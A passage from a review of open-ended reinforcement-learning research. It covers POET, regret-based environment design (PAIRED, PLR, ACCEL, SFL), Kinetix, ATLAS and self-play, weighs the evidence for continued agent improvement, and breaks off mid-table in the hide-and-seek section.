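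The games were good enough to train on. The researchers compared agents with 20 people on eight games, giving each person 100 seconds per game. Agents matched the people's average score in six of the eight. In the CoinRun copy, one agent needed 81 million steps to do this, and a second agent never did. Neither agent matched people at *VVVVVV*, a platform game that the model had rebuilt from its basic concept.

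This design space is far larger than that of any level generator, because a new game can have new rules as well as a new layout. But the games are two-dimensional and run to a few hundred lines of code, and the researchers say that current language models can't reliably write something on the scale of a modern console game. People also chose every game and variant, and under the project's motto, "What I can describe, I can create", a person still has to do the describing. Truong and colleagues suggest that methods which develop environments and agents together could take over some of that work, but they did not test such a method.

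## Did POET keep inventing and solving harder problems?

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) develops environments and agents together, so nobody has to describe the next task. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross obstacle courses. They hoped that such algorithms could keep producing new and more complex abilities without bound. A year later they published an enhanced version. The two versions test open-endedness unusually directly, because the researchers counted the new problems that each one created and solved.

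POET grew out of minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017. They evolved mazes alongside neural networks that navigate them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes became more complex over time, although nothing rewarded complexity. But the method never trained a network on a particular maze, and it discarded every maze that no current network could solve, so harder mazes arose only by drift. Wang and colleagues wanted POET to keep problems that were slightly too hard and give an agent time to learn them.

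### How POET works

The walker has a body and two legs, with motors in its hips and knees. A small neural network controls the motors using 24 sensor readings, ten of which are about the terrain. The walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using force, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

In the original version, a short list of numbers describes each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its stairs, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one pair, a flat course and an untrained agent, and then repeats these steps:

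1. Mutate courses that an agent can already handle. At regular intervals, POET picks out the courses whose own agents score at least 200. It copies them and randomly changes some of their numbers, which gives up to 512 candidates. Each candidate inherits a copy of its parent's agent.
2. Remove candidates of the wrong difficulty. POET discards a candidate if the inherited agent scores below 50, which suggests that it is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy.
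3. Rank the rest by novelty. A candidate's novelty is the average distance between its numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
4. Admit the most novel candidates. POET gives each one the best agent it can find in the population, checks the difficulty again and lets in a limited number. If the population is then too large, the oldest pairs move to an archive. POET stops training those agents, but it still compares new candidates with the archived courses so that it doesn't invent them again.
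5. Train every agent in its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, scores 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network and shifts the network towards the copies that did best.
6. Transfer agents between courses. At regular intervals, POET tries every agent in every other course, both unchanged and after one training step. If a visitor outscores the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

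The difficulty filter works much like selecting tasks by p(1−p), except that it uses a score instead of the pass rate p. Transfer is more distinctive because it lets POET exploit stepping stones, which are skills that turn out to help with another problem even though nobody would have chosen them as preparation for it.

In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to move along without fully standing up, and nothing about that course would have pushed it to stand. At iteration 400, POET created a child course with small stumps, where the same gait made the agent stumble. After several hundred more iterations, the child course's agent learned to stand and jump, and at iteration 1,175 POET transferred it back to the flat course. With further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching agent reached 309 with the same amount of training.

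Transfers replaced the resident agent in about half of the nearly 19,000 attempts in each run. That figure probably overstates how useful they were, since scores vary by chance and a transferred agent could replace a better one. An experiment without transfer gives stronger evidence that it helped. Wang and colleagues sorted difficult courses into three categories by how many of their features (stumps, gaps and roughness) exceeded a demanding threshold. POET created and solved courses in all three categories, but in three runs without transfer it never solved one in the hardest.

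### What Enhanced POET changed

The original list of numbers could describe only a few kinds of obstacle, and each number had an upper limit. In 2019, Wang and colleagues warned that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaced the list with a second type of neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network. It takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, so running it along the whole course produces the terrain. The first such networks are very simple and tend to produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add nodes and connections, and the terrain can become more intricate. In theory, these networks can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

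This meant that the novelty ranking could no longer compare courses by their stump heights and gap widths. Wang and colleagues solved this with a measure called PATA-EC, for "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization", which treats a course as new if the agents rank in a different order on it than on other courses. POET runs every current and archived agent on the course, clips extremely low and high scores, and converts the scores into ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to +0.5 for the best. The difference between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

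Suppose there are five agents. Agent E walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. The scores below are invented, and the ranks are in brackets.

| Agent | Flat ground | Gentle slope | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 (+0.5) | 270 (+0.5) | 90 (0) |
| B | 280 (+0.25) | 250 (+0.25) | 120 (+0.25) |
| C | 260 (0) | 230 (0) | 70 (−0.25) |
| D | 240 (−0.25) | 200 (−0.25) | 60 (−0.5) |
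| E | 210 (−0.5) | 160 (−0.5) | 220 (+0.5) |

The slope lowers every agent's score but leaves their order unchanged, so its distance from flat ground is zero. The distance between flat ground and stumps is √(0.5² + 0² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.17, so POET would choose the stumps over the slope. The largest possible distance with five agents is about 1.58, which occurs when one course reverses the order of the other.

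PATA-EC doesn't refer to walking, so in principle it would work for any kind of environment. However, it treats two courses as identical if the current agents rank in the same order on both, even if the courses will eventually demand different skills. To reach the same variety and difficulty on the original type of course, POET also needed about 82% more training steps with PATA-EC than with the hand-made measure.

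Under a stricter transfer rule, an agent from another course replaces the current agent only if it beats the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. With this rule, POET reached the same results on the original courses with about 80% of the computation, and the share of transfer attempts that led to a replacement fell from 50% to 22%.

The last addition was a measure of progress, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when POET creates it, judged against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and if some agent later solves it. A program therefore can't raise ANNECS just by producing endless variations that its agents can already cross.

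### The original stopped and the new version slowed

Wang and colleagues ran Enhanced POET five times, for 60,000 iterations each, with 40 active environments. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or roughly 216,000 core-hours. POET tried to create new environments every 150 iterations, or about 400 times per run.

The researchers first tested whether POET's courses were hard to learn by other methods. From each run they took three solved courses, choosing the one with the lowest starting score from the first 10%, the middle and the last 10%. They then trained new agents directly on these 15 courses, using either evolution strategies or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a separate test, they used a hand-made curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the terrain to its full height in steps of 2%. Each method got five attempts per course and as much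 computation as POET had used on the course, its direct ancestors and the transfers into them.

These methods could solve early courses but did much worse on middle and late ones. PPO solved some of the middle courses, but neither algorithm solved the late ones by direct training. In the 2019 experiments, agents trained directly on a hard course often learned to walk up to the first dangerous obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. This may explain why direct training failed on the late courses.

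The comparison favors POET because every target was a course it had already solved, making its success rate 100% by construction. The other methods might have solved courses that POET never could. The results are good evidence that POET's late courses were hard to reach by a direct route, but weaker evidence that POET would be the best way to solve a course someone else had chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance.

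The original POET's ANNECS count at first kept pace with the enhanced version's, but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the encoding, which could describe only a limited variety of obstacles, so POET gradually ran out of new courses. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line for about 30,000 iterations, then somewhat more slowly, and was still rising when the runs ended.

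The researchers attribute the slowdown to courses getting harder, so that agents need more training before their courses can reproduce and new courses appear less often. They don't show data for this, but it fits the 2019 experiments, in which solving a course took an average of 638 iterations in the easiest of the three difficult categories and 2,178 in the hardest. Growth was slightly slower over the last 30,000 iterations, but we can't tell from this whether the count was approaching a ceiling.

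Wang and colleagues write that in such a simple world, POET must eventually run out of new obstacle courses that the walker is physically able to cross. They attribute this limit to the domain and describe the algorithm itself as "arguably unbounded".

### Was the domain the only limit?

That view is reasonable, because POET's loop has no built-in stopping point and growth lasted much longer once the courses could vary more. The comparison changed the encoding, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together. But in separate tests on the original courses, the new novelty measure and the new transfer rule each reached about the same difficulty as before, with a different amount of computation. The encoding is therefore the most likely reason that growth continued, although a full-length run of the enhanced algorithm on the original courses would have been more conclusive.

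However, a larger design space doesn't necessarily contain more learnable tasks. The new encoding can describe any terrain, including cliffs that no walker could climb, so the agents will never reach the ceiling that Hughes and colleagues expected, where they can solve everything it describes. Instead, they will run out of terrain that their particular body can cross. The body, the controlling network or the training method could limit growth even if the generator had no limit.

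An independent experiment supports this. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) re-ran Enhanced POET on the same walking task with 20 active environments instead of 40. With the usual network, ANNECS began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. A smaller network did much worse. When the agents' networks could gain nodes and connections, ANNECS kept rising at a steady rate in the best variant. All the versions generated terrain in the same way, so the domain can't have been the only cause of the slowdown.

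Nasir and colleagues conclude that agents with a fixed network eventually lack the capacity for harder courses. This is uncertain because their best variant had fewer nodes than the fixed networks for most of the run. It also used a different training algorithm and evaluated many more agents, and either of these could explain its advantage. They ran each method only twice, and each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours.

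The loop can also fail in a new domain. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, adapted POET to two video games under the name PINSKY. To be accepted, a new level had to be too hard for a player pressing buttons at random but winnable by a program that plans ahead. The agents solved 85% of the accepted levels in *Solar Fox*, where the player collects coins, but only 13% in a version of *Zelda* where the player has to carry a key to several doors.

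Part of the trouble was that *Zelda* also gave points for killing monsters. One agent picked up the key, killed a monster and then swung its sword forever. When Dharna and colleagues rewarded only quick wins and penalised deaths, the share of solved levels rose to 29%. The levels also drifted towards ones that were solvable but extremely hard to learn. Mutations added objects more often than they removed them, and the oldest levels, which were usually the simplest, left the population first.

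PINSKY is an imperfect test of POET because it replaced POET's filter, which used the agents' own scores, with a planning program. POET's filter would have rejected many of the levels that were too hard for the agents. Still, the number of possible levels did not limit PINSKY, so richer environments alone would not have solved its problem.

Computation also limits Enhanced POET. To calculate PATA-EC, the algorithm has to test both archived and current agents on each candidate, so evaluating a candidate takes more computation as the archive grows. An approximation that needs less computation, such as testing only a sample of the archived agents, might work. But as the algorithm stands, "unbounded" at best describes what it could do with unlimited computation.

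### How POET does on the four questions

| Question | Original POET | Enhanced POET |
|---|---|---|
| Did new learnable tasks keep arriving? | Yes, for about 20,000 iterations | Yes, throughout 60,000 iterations |
| Did ability on held-out tasks keep rising? | Not measured | Not tracked over time; agents were mostly specialists |
| Did growth stop, or did the experimenters stop the run? | Growth stopped | The experimenters stopped the run, after growth had slowed |
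| Which parts did people supply? | The body, physics, reward, network, difficulty thresholds and list of obstacles | The same, but with an evolving network to draw the terrain instead of a list |

The evidence is weakest on whether agents could solve courses they had not trained on. Wang and colleagues took the agents from the first 80 courses solved in one run and tested each agent on all 80. Agents usually failed on courses that POET created much later than their own, and they also had limited success on earlier courses, even though those were often easier. POET had produced a collection of specialists, and no single agent could cross most of the courses.

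This affects how much a rising ANNECS count means. If agents learn narrow habits, a modest change to the terrain may defeat every existing agent, and a new agent then has to learn the changed course almost as if it were a new problem. The count goes up by one, even though the agent may not have learned a new skill.

Later studies had mixed results. Nasir and colleagues found that agents from late in a run did better on unfamiliar courses than agents from early on. Agents from their best variant failed on only 10% of 60 courses that the other methods had created. This is evidence of transfer to new terrain, though all 60 were walking courses drawn in the same way.

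Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) reported a less favorable result for POET in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*. They evolved the length and width of the walker's legs along with its controller, and compared POET with a hand-made curriculum that rotated through five courses and made four of them harder as the walkers improved. POET produced a wider variety of bodies, but the walkers from the hand-made curriculum did better on the hardest of 50 unfamiliar courses.

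That result seems to contradict the 2020 finding that a hand-made curriculum falls well short of POET, perhaps because the two experiments tested different abilities. The curriculum in Enhanced POET led towards one difficult course, while the rotating one required each population of walkers to cope with several kinds of obstacle at once. POET rewards an agent only for its score in its own course, so it does little to favour generalists. The amount of computation may also have mattered. Stensby and colleagues used about 1,900 processor hours per run, less than 1% of what an Enhanced POET run took, and they note that their POET courses never became very difficult.

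The amount of computation POET needs also explains why researchers know so little about how it behaves over long periods. Dharna and colleagues called its dynamics "still largely unknown" in 2020, when the original results came from three runs. Enhanced POET's five runs were longer but used the same walker, so we can't tell from them how long growth would last for an agent that could also carry objects, use tools or deal with other agents.

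Human design had the clearest effect on how long POET kept inventing new courses. The original version stopped when it had nearly used up its list of obstacles, and POET kept going longer after researchers gave it another way to draw terrain. Later systems, in which language models write environments as code, can vary far more than the shape of the ground. POET could not have made either change itself, because its mutations can only alter a course within the encoding people gave it.

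## Can a curriculum built on regret keep an agent improving?

POET's difficulty filter relied on score thresholds that its designers picked for one walking robot, so any other environment would need new ones. From 2020, several researchers tried to replace such thresholds with regret, the gap between the best return any agent could get on a level and the return the current agent gets. Regret is high when the agent still has a lot to gain, and zero on an impossible level because no agent could do better. In principle, it therefore picks out levels worth training on in any environment.

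### Random, hostile and regret-maximising teachers

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave this line of work its name. In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with some parameters left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Θ is the set of all permitted settings, and each setting θ produces one level. A teacher is a rule Λ that takes the agent's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over levels:

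Λ: Π → Δ(Θ),

where Π is the set of possible policies and Δ(Θ) is the set of distributions over Θ. The agent trains on levels drawn from that distribution, its policy changes, and the teacher responds to the new policy. (The full definition also lets the parameters change during an episode.) Nobody has to select the levels, but somebody still has to choose Θ.

The simplest teacher ignores the agent and draws levels at random, which researchers call domain randomisation. A hostile teacher picks the level on which the agent's return is lowest. A regret-maximising teacher picks the level with the highest value of

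Regret(π, θ) = V(π\*, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V(π, θ) is the return that π can expect on level θ, and π\* is the best possible policy for that level. The invented levels below show how the three differ.

| Level | Best possible return | Policy X: return (regret) | Policy Y: return (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 1.0 | 1.0 (0) | 0.7 (0.3) |
| Maze | 0.8 | 0.3 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.3) |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

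Suppose the agent currently follows policy X. A hostile teacher always chooses the level with the walled-in goal, because a return of 0 is the lowest available, so the agent learns nothing. A random teacher spends a third of the training on that level and another third on the corridor, which X has already mastered. A regret-maximising teacher chooses the maze, where X's regret is highest.

The agent's aim is then to make its worst regret as small as possible:

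choose π to minimise max over θ in Θ of Regret(π, θ).

This is the minimax regret objective. It ranks Y, whose worst regret is 0.3, above X, whose worst regret is 0.5, even though X has the higher average return (0.43 against 0.40). Comparing worst returns would not separate the two policies, since both get 0 when the goal is walled in.

### PAIRED uses a second agent to estimate regret

Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly built maze, so in practice a teacher has to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues did this with PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which trains three neural networks at once. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels. The adversary builds the levels by placing the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.

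Both agents try each new level several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible level because both agents fail. If the environment also rewards speed, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist finishes easy levels quickly. Once the protagonist learns that level, the adversary has to build a harder one.

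In the maze experiments, the agent could see only a small area in front of it. PAIRED's mazes started with few obstacles and short routes, then gained more obstacles and longer routes during training. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes designed by people. On one, called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a hostile teacher and 0% for agents trained on random levels. On another, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so the results give only a rough estimate of the size of PAIRED's clear advantage.

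The researchers also tested a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with an adversary that pushed on its joints. At first they limited the strength of the pushes. When they lifted the limit, the hostile adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

PAIRED's regret estimate can be wrong because it compares the agent with another learner rather than the best possible policy. If both agents fail a level that a better agent could solve, the estimate is zero. The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks in a car-racing game that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) later improved PAIRED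 until it performed about as well as the main competing methods on car racing, mazes and POET's walking task, partly by rewarding all three networks for less predictable choices.

### Replaying and editing good levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), one of those rivals, uses a random generator to make levels instead of training a network to build them. The agent attempts each new level, and PLR stores those with the highest estimated regret. At each step, PLR either tries a new random level or replays a stored one, favouring levels that have high estimated regret or that the agent hasn't seen for a while. A variant called Robust PLR uses new levels only to estimate regret and trains the agent only on replayed ones.

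PLR needs no second agent because it estimates regret from the agent's own predictions. Alongside its policy, the agent learns a value function, which predicts how much reward it will still collect. One estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results beat these predictions and ignores the times they fell short. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the predictions with the agent's best result on that level so far:

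score = average over the episode of (R_max − V(o)),

where R_max is the best return so far and V(o) is the predicted return at each observation o.

Jiang reports that PLR significantly narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new levels in 7 of the 16 Procgen games, compared with choosing levels with equal probability. But PLR can only keep levels that the random generator produces, and a random level becomes less likely to be useful as the agent improves and Θ gets larger.

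*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small changes to levels that have already proved useful. This works only if similar levels tend to have similar regret. In the maze experiment, ACCEL started with empty rooms. After the agent trained on a stored maze, ACCEL added or removed a few blocks or moved the goal, estimated the new maze's regret, and stored the maze if the estimate was high. Its mazes soon had more blocks and longer routes than those from the other methods.

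After about 350 million training steps, ACCEL's agents solved nearly all trials on the held-out mazes, while PLR's solved less than 80% (averaged over the middle half of the results). ACCEL also did better than PAIRED, but Parker-Holder and colleagues took PAIRED's figures from an earlier study that stopped training at 250 million steps.

The paper also reports strong gains on POET's walking task. ACCEL reached terrain of similar complexity to POET's with less than 0.05% as many environment interactions, and it ran on a single graphics processor. It also trained one general agent instead of a collection of specialists. This is a large improvement in efficiency, but it doesn't show whether ACCEL's terrain would keep getting harder for longer than POET's.

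### What the equilibrium guarantee promises

These methods are supported by a theorem, which is unusual in open-endedness research. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. First, the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing its own policy alone. Second, the antagonist and the adversary together make the best possible response to the protagonist. Similar results hold for Robust PLR and ACCEL if the agent trains only on levels selected for their regret.

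A second theorem gives a reason to want a minimax regret policy. Such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the rewards for success are clearly separate from the rewards for failure.

The theorems rest on demanding assumptions. One is that the networks reach an equilibrium, but Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several networks learning against one another may never do so. The theorems also assume that the teacher finds the highest regret, whereas the working methods only estimate it. The guarantee covers only the levels in Θ, so if Θ contains no doors, it doesn't extend to a maze with a locked door.

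A more basic difficulty is that the theorem describes where learning would stop, since at an equilibrium no player has a reason to change its strategy. If the agent reached zero regret on every level in Θ, a regret-maximising teacher would have no levels left that could improve it. The agent could keep improving indefinitely only if Θ contained an endless series of harder levels that it could learn.

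### Stagnation when some regret can't be removed

Learning can also stop too early. For example, two levels might look identical to the agent. Each has two doors and allows one choice, but the goal is behind the left door in one level and the right door in the other. An agent that goes left with probability q has an expected return of q on the first level and 1 − q on the second. A policy made for either level would score 1 on it, so the agent's regrets are 1 − q and q. Its worst-case regret is lowest, at 0.5, when it picks a door at random.

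The tasks might also include a maze on which the agent's regret is 0.3 and further training could bring it down to zero. A regret-maximising teacher will keep choosing the doors, where regret is 0.5 and the agent can't improve, so the agent never practises the maze. The agent already satisfies the minimax regret objective, because no policy has a worst-case regret below 0.5.

Michael Beukman and colleagues identified this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), and later papers call it regret stagnation. They proposed a stricter objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations where its worst regret is already as low as it can go, then minimises the worst regret over the remaining levels, and repeats. In the example, the agent would keep guessing at the doors while the teacher moved on to the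 maze. The worst-case regret would stay at 0.5, but the regret on the maze could fall to zero. The refinement lets the agent learn more of what Θ contains before it stops, but it doesn't add anything to Θ.

Other ways of scoring levels may have the same problem. Under p(1−p), the doors would keep the highest possible score forever, like the coin flip Foster and colleagues described. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* that a similar floor could appear under any scoring function.

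### The estimates often miss the useful levels

The value-based scores have a more immediate fault. Suppose an agent always gets a return of 0.9 on a level but predicts only 0.6. Maximum Monte Carlo gives that level a score of 0.3, even though the agent has little left to gain. On a solvable level where the agent has never received any reward, R_max is zero, so the score is about zero or lower, although the true regret may be large.

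Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how much this matters in practice. For a PLR-trained agent that steered a simulated robot by laser range readings, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with p(1−p) and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1−p), but it varied so much that it also prioritized levels the agent had mastered. They think this is probably because an agent that sees little of its surroundings predicts its returns badly. Training on high-regret levels worked well in settings simple enough to calculate regret exactly, so the fault lies in the estimates rather than the objective.

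Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), measures success directly. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the agent attempt them without learning.
2. Calculate p(1−p) for each level from the share of attempts that succeeded.
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest values.
4. Train for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random levels, then start again.

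Rutherford and colleagues also proposed a harsher test than a few hand-made mazes. They generated 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which an agent did worst, and ran the agent on those levels again to get an unbiased success rate. SFL significantly outperformed PLR, ACCEL and training on random levels in four environments. When several robots had to navigate at once, the existing methods did no better than training on random levels. SFL uses extra computation to select levels, so in two of the four environments the researchers cut its training updates until it took no more time than ACCEL.

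SFL needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and it searches only among random levels, so it may find few useful levels when these are very rare. Later work has used both learnability and regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the learnability score for its curriculum, while Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tried to improve the regret estimate. They report that their new estimate finds harder levels than earlier estimates do and that, combined with a new level generator, it outperforms existing methods, especially in larger environments.

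### Kinetix, where the learner gave out first

Most of these experiments used mazes or a single walking robot, where a level can vary in only a few ways. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) uses two-dimensional physics to build a much broader Θ. Each scene combines circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls any motors and thrusters in it. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. These parts can represent a walking robot, a pinball table, a car that has to jump a gap, and many scenes that no person would think of, but most random scenes are either trivial or impossible.

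Matthews and colleagues selected levels with SFL because PLR and ACCEL had done no better than random levels in early trials. They trained agents for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-made levels in three sizes. The agents learned to solve most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, but they improved very slowly on the large levels and sometimes got worse.

The general agent's training sometimes transferred strikingly well to new levels. In one level, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained on this level alone for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent, which had never seen the level, reached the target about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little more training. The researchers saw this kind of result on only 2 of the 74 levels.

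Two studies from 2026 then examined why agents stop improving in Kinetix. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that with the original settings, progress levelled off before 10 billion steps and then started to reverse, although the curriculum had not run out of levels. They traced the problem to the training algorithm, PPO, which repeatedly collects a batch of experience from many copies of the environment and updates the policy. With too few copies, each update is large and partly random, so a fairly good policy keeps moving around a better one without reaching it.

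With more than a million copies instead of about 2,000, running on 128 graphics processors, performance kept rising up to one trillion steps. The improvement lasted at least a hundred times longer than before, with the same task space and the same rule for choosing levels. SFL also searched more candidate levels when it had more processors, but a separate test showed that this alone did not prevent the plateau.

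Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about PLR in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*. When they extended training on small Kinetix levels from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agent's return fell during the extra steps. Its network weights kept growing, and its value function became poor at ranking outcomes. They then capped the size of the weights and had the value function predict a range of outcomes instead of a single number. With the same curriculum rule and amount of experience, the agent's return kept rising.

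On large levels, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the ordinary agent almost never solved and learned little from. This looks like regret stagnation, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues could not show that the regret was impossible to remove. A healthier learner might have reduced it.

Progress in POET lasted longer after researchers gave it a richer way to generate terrain. Fixing the learner, without changing the tasks, also prolonged progress in Kinetix.

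### Generating the task along with the level

In all these systems, the level changed but the goal stayed the same. ATLAS, introduced by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, varies both. A level is a set of rooms containing keys, balls, coloured squares and doors. A task is a sequence of instructions, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". ATLAS represents each task as a small state machine that tracks the agent's progress and gives a reward at the end.

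When a program picks tasks and levels separately, most combinations make no sense. A task may, for example, mention a red door that the level doesn't contain. Only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable, so agents trained on random pairs learned to solve almost nothing. PLR and ACCEL did far better on both random problems and 150 hand-designed ones, and the share of solvable pairs in their stores rose to nearly 100%. ACCEL eventually did about as well starting from one room, one object and one instruction as it did starting from varied problems, so simple edits were enough to build up complexity. But performance dropped by about 40% when ACCEL could make only one change at a time, so the edits had to be fairly large.

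In another experiment, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues restricted the task generator to objects present in the level, which made 83.4% of random pairs solvable. Agents trained on random pairs then did as well as those trained with a curriculum, and all of them solved roughly 92% of the hand-designed problems. The curriculum's advantage had therefore come mainly from filtering out impossible problems, most of which a better generator could avoid producing.

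Regret scores filtered problems well in ATLAS but didn't help in the early Kinetix trials, even though many levels there were also impossible. The rewards may explain part of the difference. In ATLAS, an agent gets no reward until it completes the task, so an impossible problem gives it no unexpected reward. Kinetix also rewards the agent for moving towards the target, so an impossible level can still produce unexpected rewards and a high regret score. However, Obando-Ceron and colleagues later found that PLR did better than random levels in Kinetix.

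### Growth inside a range that people chose

Most of these experiments kept producing new learnable tasks, at least for as long as the researchers looked. Later mazes had longer routes, and later ATLAS problems had more rooms, objects and instructions. These measures are weaker than POET's count of novel problems created and solved, because a larger maze may not require a new skill.

The evidence on held-out tasks is better than POET's. A single agent faced levels that people had designed independently of its curriculum, and regret-based or learnability-based training often improved its results. Still, the random generator could in principle have produced all the hand-made Kinetix levels. The trillion-step run used an even narrower test, a fixed sample of levels from the same generator that supplied the training levels. Success on that sample can't exceed 100%, so even a perfect learner's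 curve would eventually flatten.

Whether improvement stopped on its own depended on the learner's settings. With the standard settings, the agent in Kinetix stopped improving after a few billion steps. With a million copies of the environment, it was still improving when the run ended. This is the longest period of improvement in this line of work, but no test has yet shown whether that agent also got better at tasks outside its generator's range.

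People supplied the parameters, rewards, building blocks and permitted edits. In ATLAS, the generator could choose up to six rooms and up to five instructions in sequence. Near the end of training, both PLR and ACCEL favoured crowded six-room layouts, so the curriculum had reached the generator's limit on rooms.

Some agents succeeded outside the range they had trained on. Dennis and colleagues' agents coped with mazes that had a different number of blocks from any in training, although agents trained on random levels did too. Obando-Ceron and colleagues' more stable agents also did better on Kinetix levels of a different size. In both cases, the researchers chose the new range to test what the agents had already learned. No experiment described here shows a curriculum growing past the parameters its designers had set, and none of these teachers could add new parameters.

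## How far did self-play and DeepMind's XLand take their agents?

An opponent can make a task harder without changing anything in the level. Chess starts from the same position against a beginner or a grandmaster, but beating the grandmaster takes far more skill. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Two equally strong players each win about half of their decisive games, which keeps the pass rate near 0.5, where p(1−p) peaks, without anyone having to estimate regret or adjust a difficulty setting.

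The best-known example is AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody had found good hand-written rules for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn from human games or from self-play. AlphaZero used only self-play. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, a search uses those estimates to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the game's result, and the improved network makes later searches better.

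AlphaZero needed no human examples because its search found better moves to imitate and the rules determined the result of each game. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), it started with only the basic rules and beat world-champion programs in chess, shogi and Go. In chess it examined just 80,000 or so positions per second, compared with 70 million for the rival program Stockfish, according to a table in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

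Fixed rules made this possible. They let the program simulate future moves exactly, and they determine the result of every finished game unambiguously, so there is no weak verifier to exploit. They also limit how much an agent can learn. Although chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi about 10⁷¹, each game has a best possible way to play, and an agent that had found it would gain nothing from more self-play. AlphaZero also had to train on each game separately, and its skill at chess gave it no head start in Go.

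Progress in self-play is hard to judge from an agent's win rate, because it wins about half its games against an equal copy whether or not it is improving. In some games, the agent can even return to an old strategy, as when a rock-paper-scissors player learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and ends up where it began. Researchers therefore need opponents or tasks from outside the training loop to measure progress.

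### Hide-and-seek produced six stages

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tried self-play at OpenAI in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with random walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game while the hiders prepared.

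| Stage | Games played so far (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
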